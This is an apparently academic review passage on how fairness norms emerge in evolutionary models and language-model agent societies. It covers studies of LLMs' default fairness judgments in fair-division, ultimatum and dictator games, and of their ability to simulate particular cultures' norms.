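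The philosopher Cailin O'Connor has used similar models to show that a group can end up with less simply because it is small. If a minority makes up a tenth of the population and people meet at random, 90% of a minority member's encounters are with the majority, but only 10% of a majority member's encounters are with the minority. Minority members therefore adapt to the majority much faster than the majority adapts to them. If modest demands are the safest at first, the minority adopts them early, and the majority then learns that it can demand more. Risk aversion and existing discriminatory norms strengthen the effect. Unfair conventions also emerge in related models where partners first produce the good together and can take account of how much work each did, so visible effort doesn't guarantee that a rule rewarding it will emerge.

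Such models may be better at explaining why inequality persists than how it begins. In *Persistence of discrimination*, Weisbuch (2018) reworked Axtell and colleagues' model with more elaborate learning and concluded that it predicts existing biases will strengthen and last a long time, not that classes will emerge.

Evidence suggests that customs for dividing goods can depend on local history. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes survey data from over 300 Indian villages on how landowners and labourers shared the harvest. Nearly all the contracts within a village divided the crop in the same way, but the division varied between villages, even where soil, rainfall and landholdings were similar. The risk of a bad harvest may explain why people share crops at all, but it doesn't determine how much each side gets.

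### Emergence among language-model agents

Unlike the cake players, language-model agents can talk, remember and judge one another's character. In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) used them to simulate a band of prehistoric hunter-gatherers. The agents gather plants, hunt, share food, have children, and can rob or fight each other. Each simulation starts with eight agents, two of each of four moral types. Universal agents care about everyone, reciprocal agents about those who show similar concern for others, kin-focused agents about their family, and selfish agents only about themselves.

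The prompt assigns these types, and children always inherit their parent's type. No agent develops a new morality, so the only thing left to emerge is which types survive. Zhou and colleagues counted the runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps:

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, visible types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
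| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness in every setting. The totals are consistent with this, but the results for individual settings are less clear. When food was plentiful, selfish agents survived as often as reciprocal ones, and in two settings they survived more often than kin-focused ones.

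Zhou and colleagues also suggest that universal agents do best when types are hidden because nobody can mistake them for bad partners. This mechanism is sensible and would be hard to express in a fixed table of payoffs, but the evidence for it comes from few runs. Universal agents survived in four of four runs with hidden types and in four of eight with plentiful food and visible types. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in seven.

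The definition of selfishness also affects the result. Newborns start with very little health and usually need food from their parents, but Zhou and colleagues define selfish agents as having children and giving them no care. Selfish families would probably struggle even if no other agent refused to cooperate with them. Letting selfish parents feed their children would remove this handicap but, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it would blur the line between selfish and kin-focused agents.

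Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2026), leave more of the norm to emerge. Their agents fish from a shared lake. The stock collapses if they catch too much, and an agent that catches too little starves. The agents get no table of payoffs, so they learn from their own results and those of others. They can punish each other at a loss to themselves, and in every round they propose rules in ordinary language and vote for one. They do start with an assigned attitude, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant".

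Gupta and colleagues compared seven language models from 2025 or earlier, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds in each condition. When the fish regrew quickly, the choice of language model accounted for 28% of the variation in how long a society survived, and the mix of starting attitudes accounted for 2%. Some altruistic groups starved because they fished too little. When the fish regrew slowly, the choice of model accounted for 6%, and altruism helped the societies of some larger models but not those of smaller ones.

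To find out what kept the societies alive, Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the system for three of the models. Societies with neither voting nor information about others' success lasted 16 rounds on average, those with only the information lasted 18, and those with only voting lasted 27. Voting therefore seems to have contributed most to survival, but the experimenters had supplied the voting procedure. Survival is also an incomplete test of fairness, because a society could keep the lake stocked and everyone fed while a few agents took most of the catch.

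In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) found a similar dependence on the language model. They asked 225 agents to choose where to live, considering both their own satisfaction and everyone's total, without specifying how to weigh the two. Agents running on OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini mostly put themselves first, while those running on Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 put the group first even when that made them less satisfied themselves. Language models have default norms, so an agent still has values when none are assigned.

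### Did the agents produce the norm?

Anagnou and Salge argue that experiments on emerging norms usually supply both the structure of the world and the agents' goal. In one experiment they review, 24 language-model agents repeatedly meet in pairs and choose a name from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if their choices match and lose 50 if they don't, and the prompt tells each agent to maximise its points. The group settles on a shared name. This shows that the agents can sustain a convention when someone gives them a reason to, but it doesn't show what they would come to care about without that instruction.

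They propose three tests for whether a group has a norm. The agents' behaviour must become more alike. The pattern must depend, at least while it forms, on the agents' ability to reward or punish each other in some way. And repeated runs under similar conditions must be able to settle on different patterns. A naming convention can fail the last test if the population is large enough. A follow-up study found that small preferences in the language model build up as agents interact, until every population that reaches agreement chooses the same word. The population size at which this happened ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words.

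By this standard, the unequal customs between blue and orange agents qualify as norms, because either group could have gained the advantage. Skyrms's strongest result doesn't qualify, because with enough correlation nearly every population ends up dividing equally. That result suits Skyrms's aim of explaining why equal division is so widespread, but a model with only one possible outcome can't explain why Norwegians and Indians treat a lottery loser so differently.

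To find out which concerns come from a language model's training, Anagnou and Salge suggest running the same situation with and without an explicit payoff, and comparing models before and after fine-tuning. They also recommend measuring what agents do rather than what they say, since an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

### Explaining a norm and justifying it

According to these models, equal division will probably spread if people face this kind of bargain, meet in this way and copy those who do well. To apply this explanation to real people, a researcher needs evidence that these conditions held. The cake game also assumes that neither player has a special claim, so its results don't cover cases where one of them baked the cake or is starving.

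Some philosophers doubt that the cake game explains anything about justice. Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), reviewing Skyrms's book, raise the objection that a disposition to demand half has nothing specifically to do with ethics. *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?* (2000) argues that evolutionary accounts tend to contain very little about what morality is, and that on one plausible view, morality is tied to sanctions. An explanation of fairness should then cover why people blame or punish someone who demands too much. In the cake game, greedy players fail only because the demands clash, and nobody resents them for it.

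Even a complete explanation of how a norm emerged would not make it right. The same process of learning and imitation can produce equal division in one run and a society of orange and blue classes in another. If emerging were enough to justify a norm, it would justify both. Equal division gives everyone half a cake instead of the third they get in the modest–greedy population, but this argument from welfare would apply equally if a designer had imposed the equal split. It also can't settle the choice between equal division and the class society, since both average half a cake per head. Preferring equal division to the class society requires the further judgment that being blue is no reason to get less.

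## Which fairness norms do language models follow when none are assigned?

When a language-model agent has no assigned fairness rule, its default norms show in the shares it accepts or refuses and the divisions it proposes. Researchers study these defaults by asking a model whether its own share is acceptable, having it divide goods among other people, and having it play economic games with money. The results depend heavily on the task.

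### Judging its own share

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same questions that 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada, had answered in 2024. In each question, four pirates divide ten items of treasure. In one example, the whole treasure is worth 236 dollars to the respondent, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth 73 dollars. This is more than the proportional share, which is a quarter of the total, or 59 dollars.

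For each model, the researchers created 150 simulated participants, matched each one to a person, and asked it that person's ten questions in the same order. Each pair saw one of five versions:

| Version | What the respondent knows | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Own items and own values; the other items form one pile | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | Everyone's items and own values | Is your share acceptable? |
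| 3 | Everyone's items and own values | Keep your share or swap with another pirate? |
| 4 | Everyone's items, and how the others value their own share and the respondent's | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | The same as in version 4 | Keep your share or swap with another pirate? |

In versions 3 and 5, keeping the share counts as judging it fair.

The models gave the same answer as their human counterparts between 55% and 67% of the time. Random guessing would match half of the yes-or-no answers, so this is a modest result. No model could have reached 100%, because people who saw the same question often disagreed. On a more lenient measure, which compares a model's most common answer to each question with the most common human answer, the models scored between 60% and 82%.

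Larger and more capable models did not match people any better. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, came closest on both measures. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, agreed with people 61% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, which is almost fifty times the size of Phi-4, came last. All the models agreed with people most when a share was very small or very large, cases in which people also agree with one another.

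In the contested cases, most models were much stricter than people. For shares around or somewhat below a quarter of the total, people who saw only their own items accepted 80%, and people who saw everyone's accepted 86%. GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 33% and 19% in the same two conditions. Seeing the other shares made it stricter, apparently because it could find one that it would prefer to its own. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek was closer to people, accepting 77% and 73%.

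Most of the models accepted envy-free divisions even more readily than people did, but rarely accepted divisions that met only a weaker standard. People accepted these about half the time, while the most advanced models almost never did. One weaker standard is envy-freeness up to one good, under which any envy would disappear if one item were removed from the other person's share. Such standards matter because indivisible goods often can't be divided without envy. In a simulated negotiation, agents that behaved like these models would turn down many deals that people would accept.

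The swaps in version 5 suggest that the models were also more self-interested than people. Most models never made a swap that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, while a substantial fraction of people did. Han and colleagues think these people's swaps are consistent with concern for others, but some may have been mistakes. People took fewer than half of the available swaps that would have left both sides at least as well off, whereas every model took more than 80% of them. People who overlook such swaps may also give something away by accident, so the models may be less generous than people, more careful with numbers, or both.

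The standard a model used depended on the question. Han and colleagues had another language model classify the written reasoning of three of the models. When these models saw only their own items, they mostly checked whether they had a quarter of the total. When they could swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was envy-free. When asked whether a share was acceptable and shown the others' valuations, they mostly checked for envy.

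People's answers also depended on the question. They called their share acceptable in 73% of cases but kept it in only 31% when they could swap. GPT-5.6-Terra, which was supposed to resemble them, called its share acceptable in 30% of cases and kept it in 26%, so its answers differed less between the two questions.

Han and colleagues then trained two models on the human answers to bring them closer to people. Phi-4 improved on the acceptability questions, but only by giving the most common human answer instead of distinguishing fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma 3, a Google model, lost over 40% of its accuracy on the swap questions. Han and colleagues suspect that the human dataset is too small. Copying the most common answer can be a problem in a simulation because it removes disagreement. If three in four people would accept a certain share, all the simulated agents would accept it.

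### Dividing goods among other people

In the earlier study, which Hosseini also led, Hosseini and Khanna tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro as planners, who divide goods among others and receive nothing themselves. Newer models have long since replaced these 2024 ones, so the exact percentages are mostly of historical interest. The human answers come from a 2007 questionnaire by Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe. Hosseini and Khanna label the respondents "humans" and don't give their nationality.

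One of the ten problems in the questionnaire has three people, three goods and 5 units of money:

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Value to person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Value to person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If person 1 gets good 1, person 2 gets good 2 and person 3 gets good 3, they value their own goods at 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to person 2 brings everyone to 45, but person 3 still envies person 1, because person 3 values good 1 at 50. Giving the money to person 3 instead removes the envy but leaves person 2 at 40 and person 3 at 50.

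Among the human respondents, 55.1% chose the equal division and 12.7% chose the envy-free one. GPT-4o chose the equal division in 8% of its answers and Gemini in 2%, while Claude and Llama never did. The models hardly ever chose the envy-free division in this problem, but across all ten problems they favoured envy-freeness and high total welfare over equality. In another problem, where only one division gave everyone the same value, 32.6% of people chose it. GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

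GPT-4o and Claude reversed their preference when Hosseini and Khanna had them choose from four or five ready-made divisions in each of five problems. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time in all but one. Gemini and Llama still almost never picked it.

This suggests that GPT-4o and Claude had trouble finding equal divisions, not that they placed no value on equality. In their explanations, the models often describe giving out the goods one at a time to people who value them highly. That procedure tends to produce a high total value and sometimes avoids envy, but it rarely produces equality, which requires comparing whole divisions. The same model could therefore follow different norms in a simulation where agents draft a budget than in one where they vote on finished proposals.

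Telling the models what to care about had little effect. When the prompt gave the model a persona that cared about minimising inequality, GPT-4o chose a division that did so about 17% of the time, and the other models hardly ever did. Personas that favoured envy-freeness or the worst-off person worked better for GPT-4o and Claude, but both models still followed them in fewer than half of their answers.

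In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) found a similar pattern across a much larger set of problems. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide goods "fairly" in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases, without a human comparison group. They scored each division on how close it came to the highest possible total welfare and to envy-freeness up to one good. The models averaged 92–94% on welfare and 17–36% on envy-freeness. A standard algorithm, which maximises the product of people's values instead of their sum, scored lower on welfare, at 86%, but 100% on envy-freeness.

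The problem was worst when some people stated higher values for everything. The models moved towards giving those people nearly everything, as a welfare maximiser would, even though the prompt asked for fairness. In a simulated society with such a model as planner, agents would gain by exaggerating. The models did better on 4,835 real cases from the fair-division website Spliddit, where each person's values must add up to 1,000.

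When there were as many goods as people, the models were more likely to give everyone one item, even if that lowered the total. They behaved much the same whether the prompt described objects for people, heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams, although each description was only a line long. They also had to return the division without any reasoning, so these results may reflect a quick first answer more than what the models could do by reasoning through the options.

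### Replacing the word "fair" with a formula

Cookson and colleagues also tested whether a more precise instruction would help. In one prompt, they defined envy-freeness up to one good mathematically and called it a fairness criterion. In another, they posed the same condition as an abstract puzzle, without mentioning fairness or dividing goods.

The definition with the word "fairness" improved the divisions, but they still became less fair as people's total values moved further apart. With the abstract puzzle, GPT-4o and Gemini met the condition about equally well however far apart the values were, but Claude still favoured total welfare. Cookson and colleagues conclude that the best way to get a model to follow a particular criterion is to state it as a mathematical objective and leave out the word "fairness", because the word leads the model to mix the criterion with its own notions. Their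 evidence supports this for GPT-4o and Gemini, but not for Claude.

The finding is more useful for diagnosis than for building agents. Once a modeller can write the objective as a formula, a conventional program can usually achieve it more reliably than a language model. For example, if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, having people take turns picking their favourite remaining item always satisfies envy-freeness up to one good. Modellers usually use a language model because it can respond to the social situation, which the abstract puzzle removes.

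### Offers that are too low and too high

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play the ultimatum game for sums between 10 and 10,000 dollars. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the opponent was either a person or another AI. Averaged over all these settings, the models behaved very differently from one another:

| Model | Average offer | Smallest share it would accept |
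|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

The human benchmark, an average offer of slightly more than 40%, pools many experiments and has no single nationality.

Araujo and Uhlig distinguish a rational mode, in which a model keeps nearly everything and accepts almost anything, a human-like mode, and an altruistic mode, in which it offers more than half. The same model can switch between them. Llama 3.3 looks human on average, but it offered about 92% of 10 dollars when it played for itself against another AI and, by their estimate, only about 20% when it advised a person.

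Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequity aversion can't explain an offer above half. A responder with that utility function always accepts half, so offering more only costs the proposer money and leaves it with less than the responder. The usual reason given in the models' output for such offers was to avoid rejection. In one case, Mistral's advice to a person was to keep 1 dollar and give 9 to the AI. In a revised version of the study, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the seemingly altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection.

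If so, the models judged the risk badly, since an equal split is already very safe. Llama 3.2 would itself have accepted about 36% on average, yet it offered 68%. Araujo and Uhlig also caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its offer. GPT-5 mini made the opposite mistake of offering too little. If people reject anything below 25%, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, a person who followed its advice against another person would lose about nine tenths of what they could have earned.

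Comparing the ultimatum game with the dictator game shows whether models take rejection into account. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026), ten models played both. Five of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, generally offered more when the other player could reject the offer, as people do. The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more when the other player could not reject the offer. Neither fear of rejection nor a fixed amount of generosity can explain that second pattern.

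The human benchmark in this study is an ultimatum experiment with 916 people in villages in Northeast India, who played for 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Four models always offered a larger share than the villagers did, two always offered a smaller one, and four offered more at some stakes and less at others. The original experimenters worded their instructions to encourage low offers, and the villagers were playing for real money, so the results don't show that four models are more generous than Indians in general.

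Polachek and colleagues also added a sentence telling the models to decide as a human would. Seven of the ten then offered more. Most of those seven had already been offering more than the villagers, so the added sentence moved their offers further from what the villagers offered.

### Is an even split a norm or just an obvious number?

Half is the fair share under many norms, but it is also a focal point, an option that people or models may choose simply because it stands out. A model that has read many descriptions of 50–50 splits could write "5" out of 10 without any preference about who gets what. An equal split in an ordinary dictator game therefore doesn't show whether the model is following a fairness norm.

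Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, separated the explanations by multiplying what the dictator gives. If the dictator has 10 dollars and the recipient gets 3 dollars for every dollar given, a dictator who wants equality should give 2.50, which leaves both with 7.50. An altruistic dictator has more reason to give than without the multiplier, because the recipient gets three times as much from each dollar. A dictator who is drawn to the number 5 gives 5 whatever the multiplier is.

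GPT-3.5 gave away half in the standard game, which an earlier study interpreted as fairness. Dodivers and Rafai found that the number 5 as a focal point explains its choices better. For GPT-4o, altruism explained the choices better than inequity aversion did. Both models are old, but the test is still useful because it needs only a small change to the game. Running it first would help modellers who rely on agents to dislike inequality, since agents that choose 5 only because it is a focal point will behave differently once transfers involve a loss or a gain.

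The focal-point problem affects one of the most detailed attempts to measure what models value. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had ten models play a dictator game in which the dictator kept everything if the recipient refused the offer. Most models offered close to half in at least some versions of the prompt. Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little or nothing.

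Cook and colleagues fitted a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula to these offers and concluded that most of the models are more averse to inequality than people are. Their human benchmark is Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, which again pools many experiments instead of describing one country. For every model they could fit except Maverick, the estimated aversion to being ahead (β in Fehr and Schmidt's notation) is between about 1.5 and 3.7, although Fehr and Schmidt ruled out values of 1 or more. Values this high imply that a model would throw money away to reduce its lead, but the experiment didn't test this.

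The size of these estimates deserves little weight. The fitted formula has three unknowns: the aversion to being ahead (β), the aversion to being behind, and the randomness of the answers. But the offers show only how quickly they become rarer below half and above it. An agent with a β of 1 and no aversion to being behind produces the same pattern of offers as one with a β of 1.5, an aversion to being behind of 0.5 and twice as much randomness. If a model's offers cluster around half, the formula implies a β above 0.5, which is higher than the human average of 0.33. Even that conclusion assumes that the model chose half because of the payoffs and not because half is a focal point.

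The models' explanations suggest another source for their offers. Phi-4's justification for offering 40% included the claim that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That finding comes from the ultimatum game and is irrelevant to a dictator who loses nothing if the offer is refused. The model seems to have matched the prompt to a famous experiment and reproduced its typical result.

Cook and colleagues disguised the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount, and if the buyer refuses, the trader sells at full price. As in the dictator game, the trader does best by offering nothing. The models' offers moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing.

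This doesn't necessarily mean the models' fairness was superficial. Few people would think a currency trader owes an institutional buyer a discount, and people give less to recipients who are more socially distant from them. The Orma contributed generously to a common pot because it reminded them of village collections, and they might have treated a currency trade very differently. To find out whether the models overreact to the disguise, researchers would have to give both versions to people as well.

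A model's offers also depend on the role the prompt gives it. Mistral Small 3.2 offered about 6% when it advised the dictator and about 51% when the prompt described the same game and told it to play the dictator. Llama 3.3 showed the same tendency in the ultimatum game. The difference makes some sense, since an adviser's job is to serve the person asking, but it means that a simulation that asks the model "What should this person do?" can produce a different society from one that tells it "You are this person."

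### Is there one default, and whose is it?

A researcher who uses only one prompt can easily conclude that a model has stable values. Araujo and Uhlig cut their repetitions from 100 to 50 because the answers varied so little. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025), models repeatedly divided 100 points between themselves and someone else at changing exchange rates. On an index where 1 means all the choices fit a single utility function, GPT-4o scored 0.994 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.999.

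But consistency within one task doesn't carry over to others. When Wang and colleagues replaced open-ended answers with multiple choice, the results of about half of their behavioural games changed significantly. Giving the models an occupation also changed their preferences. Cook and colleagues tested 60 detailed American personas and found much weaker effects in every model except Gemma 3. The personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than about 6% for any other model. The two studies used different models and kinds of persona, so a modeller can't assume that a persona will work or that it will be harmless.

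The evidence therefore suggests that models have no single stable default. A few tendencies recur, such as approving of envy-free divisions and preferring high total welfare when the model is the planner, but even these can conflict. The 2024 models accepted large inequalities as planners to raise the total, while most of the newer models, as recipients, refused shares that people usually accept. If both tendencies were present in one simulation, the planner would keep proposing divisions that the other agents reject, and this conflict would come from the roles in the prompts, not from anything known about people.

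Whose norms the defaults resemble is harder to say, partly because the studies compare models with such different people:

| Study | Task | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Judging one's own share | 150 people, mostly from the United States and Canada |
| Hosseini and Khanna | Dividing goods among others | Questionnaire respondents from 2007, nationality not given in the comparison |
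| Cookson and colleagues | Dividing goods among others | None |
| Araujo and Uhlig | Ultimatum game | Pooled experiments, no single nationality |
| Cook and colleagues | Dictator game | Pooled experiments, no single nationality |
| Polachek and colleagues | Ultimatum and dictator games | Villagers in Northeast India (ultimatum game only) |

None of these comparisons shows a close match. The most careful one, with North Americans, found agreement of at most 67%. Some models fall outside the range of known human societies. GPT-5 mini's average offer of 7.5% is far below the Machiguenga's 26%, and the averages for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 are above the Lamelara's 58%. This may be partly because the models' averages include games against other AIs.

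These studies can't confirm the natural guess that models trained mostly on Western text have Western norms by default. None of them gives the same task to people in several countries and checks which country's responses the model's are closest to. Their main tasks also don't vary whether someone earned their money or got it by luck, the distinction on which countries differ most. A model that offers half of a windfall could therefore be following either an egalitarian or a meritocratic norm.

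## Can a language model represent the fairness norms of a particular culture?

If a language model's default norms are unsuitable, a designer can tell the model to answer as a member of a particular society. If this worked, researchers could simulate a Hadza camp or a Punjabi market without running experiments there. Researchers have tested this on small-scale societies, on a survey of economic preferences in 74 countries, and in debates between agents with different cultural values. The models often get the direction of a difference between groups right, for example that women are more altruistic than men. They are much less reliable about how large the difference is, how much people in one society disagree, and what sets one country apart from another.

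### Six societies described from the web

In *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025) built "synthetic cultural agents" for six small-scale societies. Five of these (the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimané, Aché and Orma) had already played the ultimatum game in Henrich and colleagues' field experiments, but the Yanomami of the Amazon rainforest had not.

Building an agent takes four steps:

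1. A program searches Google for what characterises the group and copies the text of the top results.
2. It cuts the text into overlapping chunks of 2,000 words and retrieves the most relevant ones.
3. GPT-4 uses these chunks to write a cultural profile, which covers the group's way of life, economy, politics, kinship and values.
4. The profile goes into a prompt that tells GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to answer as a representative member of the group.

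As a proposer, the agent doesn't name its own offer but answers yes or no to each possible offer from 0 to 100% of a day's wage, in steps of ten percentage points. As a responder, it accepts or rejects each of the same offers. The researchers repeated every question 100 times. All 100 answers come from one description of a typical member of the society, so they vary because of randomness in the model, not disagreement among the Hadza or the Orma.

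González Bonorino and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the six agents and concluded that the agents' behaviour qualitatively resembles that of real people. Putting their counts next to the field results makes the resemblance look weak:

| Group | Average offer by people | Average of the offers the agent agreed to make | Offers people rejected | Offers of 10–30% the agent rejected | Equal splits the agent rejected |
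|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 26% | 57% | 1 of 21 | 54% | 43% |
| Hadza | 27% and 40% (two camps) | 55% | 13 of 55 | 77% | 17% |
| Tsimané | 37% | 56% | 0 of 70 | 68% | 41% |
| Orma | 44% | 58% | 2 of 56 | 72% | 46% |
| Aché | 51% | 55% | 0 of 51 | 73% | 39% |

The real groups' average offers range from about a quarter to a half, while the agents' averages are all within a few points of each other. The Machiguenga agent agreed to offer 60% in 75 of 100 trials and 20% in only 7, although most real Machiguenga offered less than 30%.

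The agents' rejection rates are less accurate. The Aché agent rejected nearly three quarters of low offers and more than a third of equal splits, while the real Aché accepted every offer. González Bonorino and colleagues acknowledge that their agents reject too many offers, and suggest that the profiles may reflect how far these societies have joined the market economy since the experiments. That could explain some rejections of low offers, but people in market economies very rarely reject equal splits.

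The resemblance comes mainly from the Hadza agent, which rejected more low offers than the other four agents in the table, as the real Hadza did. But it was only four points ahead of the Aché agent, a gap that could easily be due to chance, whereas the real Hadza and Aché were at opposite ends of the scale.

The dictator game didn't work well. The six agents answered no about 97% of the time across all possible divisions. The Yanomami agent said yes only 4 times in 1,100. González Bonorino and colleagues describe it as close to purely self-interested, but a self-interested dictator would agree to give nothing, and this agent did so only once in 100 trials. The model probably didn't process the yes-or-no format correctly.

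### Profiles written by outsiders

The sources for the Hadza profile included Wikipedia, National Geographic, a radio network's article about gut bacteria and a blog post calling the Hadza lifestyle "depression-proof". González Bonorino and colleagues point out that most people who write such texts are themselves WEIRD, and they suggest using songs and stories that ethnographers have collected from the groups.

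Outsiders' descriptions tend to emphasise a group's ideals. In one trial, the Hadza agent refused an offer of 6 dollars out of 10 because taking more than the proposer would violate Hadza egalitarianism. Yet many real Hadza hunters share only reluctantly. The agent followed the published ideal, and a modeller who had read only the same web pages would have no reason to doubt it.

Another worry is that a model may have read about the experiments. The results for the five societies are well known, and a web search could return pages that mention them. Recall can't have helped the agents much here, since their numbers are so far from the published ones, but recall would be a serious problem if a newer model came closer. González Bonorino and colleagues didn't test for this, but they propose a good solution, which is to simulate a society that nobody has studied and then run the experiment there.

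GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. The researchers report comparable results from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which have since been replaced. A current model would probably answer the yes-or-no questions better, but it would still depend on what outsiders have written about the culture.

### A global survey with synthetic respondents

Larger countries have much better data. The Global Preference Survey of 2012 measured six economic preferences among about 80,000 people in 76 countries. Three of the six are close to fairness:

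- **Altruism** combines how willing people are to give to good causes and how much of an unexpected windfall they would donate.
- **Positive reciprocity** is the willingness to return a favour, for example with a gift for a stranger who helped.
- **Negative reciprocity** is the willingness to punish unfair treatment at a cost to oneself, as a responder does by rejecting a low offer.

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* repeats the survey with language models in place of about 70,000 of the original respondents in 74 countries. For each respondent, the model received the person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated ability, and then answered the questions one at a time. Seven models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek were used in eight set-ups, because GPT-4o mini ran twice, once in the local languages and once in English.

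| Preference | Countries where predictions and real answers were positively correlated | Rise in the real score per unit of predicted score | The same, after accounting for gender, age and ability | Number of distinct scores, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 92.5% | 0.075 | 0.034 | 10% |
| Positive reciprocity | 83.3% | 0.070 | 0.035 | 16% |
| Negative reciprocity | 85.3% | 0.082 | 0.013 | 14% |

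All figures are averages over the eight set-ups. The correlations are positive in most countries, so the models' predictions contain some information about who is generous. But the third column is not close to 1, as it would be if the predictions were accurate. The fourth column shows that at least half of this weak relationship comes from the models capturing how preferences vary with gender, age and ability. A modeller could get much the same information from a table of survey averages.

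### Right order, wrong size

A correlation measures whether higher predictions go with higher real scores, but not whether the predictions are at the right level or vary enough. Suppose three people would donate 0, 20 and 70 dollars of a 100-dollar windfall, and a model predicts 40, 41 and 42. The rank correlation is 1 because the order is correct. Yet the average prediction is 41 dollars instead of 30, and every prediction is off by more than 20 dollars. A simulation of charitable giving based on these predictions would have no free-riders or large donors.

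Among real respondents in the survey, women scored 0.10 higher than men on altruism. All eight set-ups got the direction right, but seven put the gap between 0.24 and 0.45. An agent-based model built on these answers would correctly have women giving more than men, but would greatly exaggerate the difference.

The last column of the table shows how little the models' answers varied. DeepSeek V3 gave all its simulated respondents in Botswana the same altruism score. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the survey's organisers filled in missing answers with estimates, which adds extra values to the human data. But the models' answers also varied little on trust, which the survey measures with a single question and no estimates. That question has eleven possible answers, and the model with the most varied answers used about seven of them in an average country.

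Differences between countries were even harder to reproduce. The audit checked whether the models' country averages reproduced 35 published findings, such as a link between altruism and strong family ties. GPT-4o reproduced 13 of them, and the other set-ups reproduced between 1 and 9. Real respondents in countries further from the equator are more willing to punish unfairness. None of the set-ups reproduced this pattern, and three showed a significant relationship in the opposite direction.

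Simulating more people wouldn't fix these errors, because the models were consistently wrong about the countries, not just noisy. When the audit split each country's synthetic respondents into two random halves, the halves had almost identical averages. The audit concludes that synthetic respondents can help generate hypotheses and test a study's design but can't replace representative surveys.

### Do agents keep the values they are given?

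A survey includes each question once, but agents in a simulated society must act on their values over many encounters. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) distinguishes a lack of value faithfulness, where an agent fails to express its assigned values from the start, from value drift, where it expresses them at first and then changes.

Researchers created about 1,200 personas from real respondents to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes. Each persona had a place on two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and participation. Each persona also included the respondent's demographic details and a randomly chosen communication style.

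Agents from different cultures met in pairs to discuss topics such as unemployment benefits, the retirement age and fair prices for farmers. Each agent had about six conversations and kept a summary of earlier ones. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then classified the values each agent had expressed. On the strict measure, an agent with traditional values passed only if it was classified as at least leaning traditional. On the lenient measure, it also passed if it was classified as balanced.

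| Model | Faithful in the first two conversations (strict) | Faithful (lenient) | Drifted later (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% |

More than half of the agents failed at the start, except among those running on GPT-4o under the lenient measure. Few agents changed afterwards. A modeller who checked only for drift would find the agents stable but miss that many of them consistently expressed the wrong values.

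These percentages are approximate because it is difficult to judge values from a conversation. On a sample of 40 conversations, agreement between the judge and two human annotators was 0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so some of the apparent failures may be the judge's mistakes. But the gap between early failure and later drift is wide enough that it probably doesn't depend on the judge.

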